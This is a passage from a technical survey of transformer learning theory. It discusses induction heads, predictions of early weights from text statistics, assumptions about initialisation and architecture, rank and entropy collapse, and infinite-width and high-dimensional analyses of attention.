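The theorem shows that weights that start in this 28-dimensional space stay in it under gradient descent on the population loss. It doesn't show that training from ordinary random weights moves them towards the space, although the weights became aligned with it in the experiments. The proof also assumes orthonormal token and position vectors, merged key-query matrices and fixed value matrices. Musat and colleagues only sketch an extension to trainable value matrices.

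In the experiments, learning occurred mostly along four of the 28 coordinates. Three of them form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The fourth stores each token's usual partner in the weights. When Musat and colleagues restricted training to these four coordinates, the results closely followed those of unrestricted training.

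Token frequencies determine how the two mechanisms compete. The model memorises the usual continuations of common tokens first, which solves the routine cases, so the induction head gets its gradient only from the rest. Suppose 10% of final tokens are too rare to memorise, and a common token has an unusual continuation 10% of the time. Memorisation then leaves $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$ of cases unsolved, so the induction head's gradient is about 19% of what it would be without memorisation. If the relevant pair appears three times in a long context instead of once, the gradient roughly triples.

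Symmetric data do not always determine which solution training reaches. A three-layer transformer can form an induction head from any two of its layers, and in the experiments the starting weights determined which of these circuits the model learned.

Real words are much less interchangeable than these tokens. If each of the 500 pairs had its own frequency, but the two tokens in each pair were still interchangeable, the symmetry would allow about 250,000 different values in the matrix instead of three. Musat and colleagues extend the theory to more complicated relations between tokens, but the description is short only if the data are highly symmetric.

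### Predicting early weights from natural text

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, ICLR 2026) predicts the early weights of a language model from word statistics in ordinary text. It is the best counterexample to the criticism that such theories work only on artificial data. The transformer it analyzes can have any modest number of attention layers, along with positional encodings and skip connections, and all its weights train together by gradient descent from small random values.

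After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix $W_O$, each layer's value matrix $V$ and each merged key-query matrix $W$ are approximately

$$W_O\approx s\eta\,\bar B,\qquad V\approx\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top,\qquad W\approx\left(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\bar Q$$

The three matrices on the right come from the text alone. $\bar B$ records which words directly follow which, and $\bar\Phi$ records which words tend to appear anywhere earlier in the context. $\bar Q$ combines these statistics to measure how much one word helps predict what follows another.

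For words $i$ and $j$ in a vocabulary of $|\mathcal V|$ words,

$$\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\left(P(j\mid i)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\right)$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P(j\mid i)$ is the probability that $j$ comes next. If "red" makes up 0.1% of a text and "ball" follows it 10% of the time, the entry is about 0.0001 in a vocabulary of 3,000 words.

The formulas follow from the order in which the matrices start learning. At first the model gives every word the same probability, so the output matrix's gradient is the average difference between the actual next word and a uniform guess, which is $\bar B$. The value gradient contains the output weights, so it is zero until the second step and then grows in proportion to them. Summing over $s$ steps gives the factor $0+1+\dots+(s-1)=\binom{s}{2}$. The attention gradient contains both the output and value weights, so attention starts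 learning at the third step.

The model in this calculation reintroduces some of the earlier assumptions, even though the data contain no invented signal or noise. It represents each word as a one-hot vector, which makes the vectors sparse and those of different words orthogonal. The approximation also requires the weights to stay small, so it replaces a restriction on the data with a restriction on training time.

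The theorem covers only a very short period of training. For three layers, sequences of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005, its conditions allow five steps. Even within those steps, its error bound for the attention weights is more than a thousand times larger than the predicted term, so support for the formula for that term has to come from experiments.

Im and colleagues trained this three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using the 3,000 most common words. Over 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. The match lasts far longer than the theorem guarantees. But the loss had fallen only from 8.00 to 5.35 by then, which is equivalent to guessing among about 211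 equally likely words.

The predicted matrices contain recognisable associations. "Red" goes with "truck" and "balloon" in $\bar B$, while "fish" goes with "pond" and "lake" in $\bar\Phi$. To see how much the model relied on them, Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one trained matrix at a time:

| Component removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.35 |
| One attention matrix | 5.35–5.36 |
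| One value matrix | 6.19–6.53 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

The output and value components clearly matter, while the attention component has almost no effect. So at this stage the theory describes the attention weights but explains little of what the model does.

Im and colleagues also compared the theory with Pythia-1.4B, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model with public checkpoints from throughout training. Because Pythia has multiple attention heads and feedforward layers, its weights don't correspond directly to the formulas. They passed in one token at a time, calculated which tokens each layer represented similarly, and compared the pattern with the theory's predictions from 100,000 samples of web text. They made a similar comparison for attention, averaged over heads.

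Early in training, token representations agreed closely with the theory in every layer, and attention agreed in every layer except the first. The agreement then faded gradually, starting in the earlier layers. Individual heads in a middle layer specialised sooner than those near the beginning or end. A second collection of web text gave very similar results.

This is weaker evidence than the TinyStories comparison. It compares covariance matrices, whose cosine similarity is never negative, so even unrelated ones can look somewhat alike. It also passes in single tokens, which leaves out the effect of context on the representations.

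## What the theories assume about initialisation, architecture and training

Im and colleagues could work with natural text because they kept the weights small and the training short. Other theorists also simplify the starting weights, the network or the training procedure to make a proof possible. Some of these simplifications only shorten the algebra, but others change what the network learns.

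### Four kinds of starting point

| Starting weights | Examples | What the start supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Yu Huang and colleagues on regression, Wu and Cao | Uniform attention and exact symmetry between features |
| Small Gaussian | Jiang and colleagues, Bingrui Li and colleagues | Nearly uniform attention, with small random preferences |
| Multiple of the identity | Hongkang Li and colleagues on in-context learning, Bu and colleagues | Matching tokens attend to each other from the first step |
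| Close to the solution | Hongkang Li and colleagues on vision, Jelassi and colleagues' idealised case | A separate direction for each pattern, or the signal direction itself |

Starting the weights at zero makes the mathematics much simpler because it preserves symmetries in the data that let a few numbers describe all the weights. Random starting weights break these symmetries, so a proof must also show that the random differences stay unimportant.

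Separate key and query matrices can't both start at zero, because neither would then have a gradient. In *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), both matrices are diagonal, and in each coordinate one matrix's weight starts at zero and the other's doesn't. The product of the two weights is zero, so attention starts uniform, but the non-zero weight gives the zero weight a gradient.

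For matrices that aren't diagonal, Sheen and colleagues require an initialisation that already depends on the data. The directions that the key matrix stretches must include the tokens the network should attend to, and those of the query matrix must include the queries. Training then changes only how strongly the matrices stretch these directions, so the network never has to find them, although finding directions is the main task in most feature-learning analyses. Bingrui Li and colleagues say this condition seems hard to verify in practice.

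An identity start gives the network a smaller advantage, the ability to compare tokens before training begins. This ability is a substantial part of the solution to the in-context tasks, which consist largely of finding matching examples. With independent Gaussian query and key matrices, two identical tokens score no higher on average than two unrelated ones. Trockman and Kolter found a pattern similar to the identity start in pretrained weights, which makes this start more plausible for fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

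### The size of the random weights

Jiang and colleagues use Gaussian weights, as practitioners do, but their theorem allows only a narrow range of sizes. If the query and key matrices have $d_h$ columns, the variance $\sigma_h^2$ of their entries must satisfy

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{d_h}\,\ell^{2}}\le\sigma_h^2\le\frac{m}{\sqrt{d_h}\,\ell^{3/2}},\qquad m=\min\left\{\frac{1}{\|\mu\|^2},\frac{1}{\sigma_p^2d}\right\},\quad \ell=\log\frac{6N^2M^2}{\delta}$$

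where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 1,000 images of 16 tokens and a failure probability of 1%, $\ell$ is about 26, so the largest allowed variance is only about five times the smallest.

The upper limit keeps attention close to uniform at the start. If we ignore the one long noise token, a typical starting score is at most $\ell^{-3/2}$, or 0.008 in this example. The lower limit keeps the queries and keys long enough for attention to learn in time, because a training step changes a score in proportion to their squared lengths. The squared lengths are about $\sqrt{d_h}$ times a typical starting score, so attention in a wide network can start nearly uniform and still change quickly.

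Apart from the powers of $\ell$, this scale is close to ordinary practice. Transformers normally divide every score by $\sqrt{d_h}$, whereas Jiang and colleagues leave out the division and shrink the starting weights instead. They set a separate scale for the value weights and give only an upper limit for it. Bingrui Li and colleagues use a single scale for all three matrices.

Both groups ran their simulations with unusually small starting weights. Jiang and colleagues divided the defaults in PyTorch, a standard software library, by 16. Bingrui Li and colleagues used a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt d$, a tenth of the common choice $1/\sqrt d$.

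### How large the network has to be

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues also requires a very large network. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the conditions for a target training loss of $\epsilon$ are

$$d_h\ge\max\{\mathrm{SNR}^4,\mathrm{SNR}^{-4}\}\,\frac{N^2}{\epsilon^2},\qquad d\ge\frac{N^2}{\epsilon^2}\,d_h$$

With 1,000 training images, a target loss of 0.1 and an SNR of 1, the head width $d_h$ must be about $10^8$ and the token dimension $d$ about $10^{16}$. The query matrix alone would have $10^{24}$ entries. Reducing the SNR to 0.1 makes both dimensions 10,000 times larger. By comparison, the base version of the original vision transformer has a head width of 64 and a token dimension of 768.

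The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a network of realistic size. Its conclusion may still hold for such networks, because the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The paper's simulations suggest that the conditions are much too strict. For 20 examples, a target loss of 0.01 and an SNR of 1, the conditions would require a head width of about 4 million and a token dimension above $10^{13}$. Jiang and colleagues used a head width of 512 and a token dimension of 1,024, and the boundary between low and high test loss still had the predicted shape.

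The ratio of token dimension to number of training examples may matter more than the size of either. At an SNR of 1, the theorem requires a token dimension of at least $N^4/\epsilon^4$, while practitioners train vision transformers with 768-dimensional tokens on more than a million images. With so many more examples than dimensions, the noise tokens can't all be nearly orthogonal, and the value weights can't store each one separately. Simulations with at most 20 examples don't test this regime.

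### Merging the key and query matrices

A merged key-query matrix can produce the same attention as two separate matrices that are wide enough, but training may reach a different solution. Sheen and colleagues prove this for a network that attends from a given query vector $z$ and has a fixed head. The head gives each token a value, and in each example one "optimal" token supports the correct label best. The loss keeps falling as the attention scores grow, so the weights grow without limit, and the theorem is about the direction in which they grow.

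In that direction, the optimal token's score must exceed every other token's by a fixed margin:

$$(x_{\mathrm{opt}}-x_l)^\top W z\ge1\quad\text{for every other token }x_l$$

Many matrices $W$ satisfy this. Davoud Ataee Tarzanagh and colleagues showed earlier that training a merged matrix leads to the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Sheen and colleagues prove that training separate matrices leads instead to the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Minimising this sum tends to set some singular values to zero, so the resulting matrix often has low rank.

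Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and the only condition is $\beta_1+0.5\,\beta_2\ge1$. The merged matrix grows in the direction $(0.8,\,0.4)$ because the gradient on the first entry is always twice the gradient on the second. Training separate matrices moves their product towards the direction $(1,\,0)$, because each entry is then a product of two weights that amplify each other, so it grows exponentially with its accumulated gradient. When the accumulated gradients are 10 and 5 in suitable units, the first entry is 148 times the second.

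Both solutions select the right token in training, but they can disagree on new inputs. If a new input contributes −0.3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the merged solution puts the token ahead by 0.16, while the separate solution puts it behind by 0.3. Merging can therefore change what a theory predicts about generalisation. Sheen and colleagues note that the nuclear-norm result agrees with evidence that pretrained transformer weights tend to have low rank.

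The proof covers only the case where the weights converge in direction, the loss starts fairly low, and all the non-optimal tokens in an example have the same value. For matrices that aren't diagonal, it also requires the data-dependent initialisation described above, and the optimal tokens of different examples must be orthogonal.

Merging also makes little difference in some settings. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian theory that starts from a probability distribution over random weights and calculates which attention patterns become most probable given the training data. It doesn't follow training step by step. When each token has far more coordinates than there are tokens in the sequence, merged and separate matrices give the same starting distribution over attention patterns. The distributions over the matrix product still differ,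 and the result doesn't imply that gradient descent takes the same path in both cases.

### What changes without the softmax

Lavie and colleagues also compare softmax and linear attention on a task in which the network must output the previous token at every position, which is the first half of an induction head. Softmax attention stays uniform until the training set reaches about 300 sequences, then jumps to the previous token. Linear attention makes no use of the context when the training set is small, attends to all tokens equally when it is larger, and gradually shifts to the previous token as it grows further. Experiments on networks trained with Adam confirmed these transitions. A theory restricted to linear attention would not predict the sudden jump.

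The softmax can also affect the final error. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) compares types of attention on a regression task whose target depends on a single token and finds that only softmax reaches the lowest error any method could achieve.

For Gaussian tokens and very long prompts, however, the difference disappears. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) shows that softmax attention then acts as a linear operation. If the tokens have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and $u$ is the vector that determines their scores, the attention output is

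$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[x\,e^{\langle u,x\rangle}\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{\langle u,x\rangle}\big]}=\Sigma u$$

which is linear in $u$. Results for linear attention can then carry over to softmax attention, but the tokens in language are far from Gaussian.

### Fixed parts and unlimited data

Fixing the last layer matters little if the value matrix before it is trainable. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the output depends on the value matrix $W_V$ and the last layer $w_O$ only through their product $W_Vw_O$, and training $W_V$ can turn this product into any vector. Fixing $w_O$ therefore doesn't limit which functions the network can represent, though it does affect how fast the product changes.

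Fixing the values themselves is a stronger assumption. Sheen and colleagues, Sakamoto and Sato, and Yu Huang and colleagues (in the regression task) all supply suitable values in advance. Their theories can explain how attention finds a token, but not how the network learns that the token is useful. Training the parts one after another avoids this limitation, but it imposes an order of learning that joint training may not follow.

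Many theories also train on the population loss. *Attention-based PCA* does so explicitly for simplicity, and Yu Huang and colleagues, Wu and Cao, and Musat and colleagues make the same choice. The gradient then has no sampling error, and any symmetry in the data holds exactly. There is also no finite training set to memorise, so theorems proved this way can't distinguish benign from harmful overfitting.

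### Adding layers to the SignGD model

Most of these theories cover a single attention layer and leave out residual connections. Bingrui Li and colleagues tested how much this matters for the four stages of SignGD by training networks with two or three attention layers on their synthetic data, with and without residual connections and perceptron layers, and tracking the first attention layer.

In stage II, the query noise and key noise of each neuron and example take on the same sign. The number of matching pairs after ten steps, out of 2,000, was almost as high in every deeper network as the 1,967 in the original one:

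| Network | With residual connections | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Two attention layers | 1,966 | 1,976 |
| Three attention layers | 1,968 | 1,949 |
| Two layers with perceptrons | 1,951 | 1,963 |
| Three layers with perceptrons | 1,922 | 1,936 |

The differences appear later in training. With residual connections, all four stages occurred, but the last reversal of signs often stopped halfway, and it stopped earlier in networks with perceptron layers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the computer rounding extremely small gradients to zero, which stops the weights from moving.

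Without residual connections, the later stages no longer followed the theory. The signal token's attention to itself rose instead of falling, some of the key noise changed direction repeatedly, and the noise values no longer grew steadily. The early part of the theory therefore seems to hold in deeper models, while the rest depends on residual connections, which the theory omits. The experiments don't show what the later layers learn.

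### Why deep transformers need residual connections

Li and colleagues suggest that the instability may come from rank collapse, in which all tokens end up with nearly the same representation. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) calculates when this happens in a randomly initialised transformer. The theory includes residual connections, layer normalisation (which rescales every token to a standard length) and perceptrons. It is exact in the limit of very wide networks and very long sequences, though part of the derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics.

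The outcome depends on the size of the query and key weights. If the attention scores in a sequence of $T$ tokens are Gaussian with standard deviation $\beta\sqrt{\log T}$, the largest score is about $\sqrt2\,\beta\log T$, and its exponential is about $T^{\sqrt2\beta}$. The softmax's denominator is about $T^{1+\beta^2/2}$ if many tokens contribute to it. The second exponent exceeds the first by $(1-\beta/\sqrt2)^2$, and this gap closes at $\beta=\sqrt2$.

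Below that value, attention spreads over many tokens, so every token receives nearly the same average, which leads to rank collapse. Above it, a few random tokens receive a large share of the attention; the paper's term for this is entropy collapse. At $\beta=1.8$, the attention is as concentrated as if fewer than five tokens shared it equally, however long the sequence. For sequences of realistic length, the change is gradual, and deviations from the theory begin at about half the critical value.

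Residual connections can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend small query and key weights together with strong residual connections. If $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between two tokens, their update rules for small $\beta$ imply that each attention layer changes it according to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\longrightarrow\;\left(1+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\alpha^2}\right)\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

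where $\sigma_v$ is the scale of the value weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the residual connection. With $\sigma_v^2=0.2$ and a starting similarity of 0.01, 60 layers raise the similarity to 0.998 if $\alpha=1$, but only to 0.16 if $\alpha=2$. This leaves out the perceptron layers, which also make tokens more similar. Without a residual connection, a single layer is enough for collapse.

The experiments agree with this. Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer language models on children's stories with $\beta\approx0.02$. The models with $\alpha=1.5$ or 2 learned, but the one with $\alpha=1$ didn't. With $\beta=1.8$, even 12-layer models failed at every residual strength tested.

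Layer normalisation matters because the critical value of $\beta$ depends on the length of the token vectors. Doubling their length divides the critical value by four, from 1.41 to 0.35, so a network whose token vectors grow from layer to layer could end up in entropy collapse.

These results help to explain why one-layer theories can omit residual connections. The models of Jiang et al. and Bingrui Li et al. both start with nearly uniform attention, which makes all the attention outputs nearly identical. This does no harm, because the models add up or average the outputs anyway. But a second attention layer would receive almost indistinguishable tokens.

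Giorlandino and Goldt describe the network before training and don't predict what it learns. They find that the query and key gradients vanish at the start of training as sequences become long, if $\beta$ is small. The token vectors still receive a gradient through the residual connections, and once they have changed, the vanishing-gradient result no longer applies.

### Infinite width and exact high-dimensional limits

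Feature-learning analyses identify which direction the weights learn, but they assume a very small architecture. By contrast, *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses transformers with many heads and layers, letting the number of heads or layers, or the key and query dimension, grow to infinity. It identifies ways of scaling the weights for which this limit exists and attention keeps changing throughout training. It describes the limit with dynamical mean field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions of many individual weights with their average effect.

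The resulting equations track the similarities between the network's internal representations of different inputs, and between their gradients. The theory comes much closer to real architectures than a one-layer model does. But it doesn't directly answer whether a network has learned signal or noise, because similarities alone don't determine this. Bordelon and colleagues also find that the description depends on which quantity becomes infinite and how the attention layers are scaled, so there is no single infinite transformer to compare with a real one.

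*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) calculates the error of a single attention head exactly. It assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to $d^2$, the number of entries in a $d\times d$ key-query matrix, while the number of tokens per example stays fixed. The training and test errors of the weights with the lowest training loss then follow from an optimisation problem with six unknowns. The paper compares the predicted singular values of the weights with those of networks trained by Adam at $d=200$ on 2,000 to 1.6 million examples.

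This approach predicts error values, including the constants that feature-learning theorems leave open. It covers cases where data points far outnumber dimensions, while Jiang and colleagues need the opposite. But it describes the minimum of the loss and not how training reaches it, so it can't predict which features the network learns first or whether an optimiser reaches that minimum. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) comes closer to describing training by calculating the exact test error after a prescribed series of training steps, but that schedule simplifies ordinary joint training.
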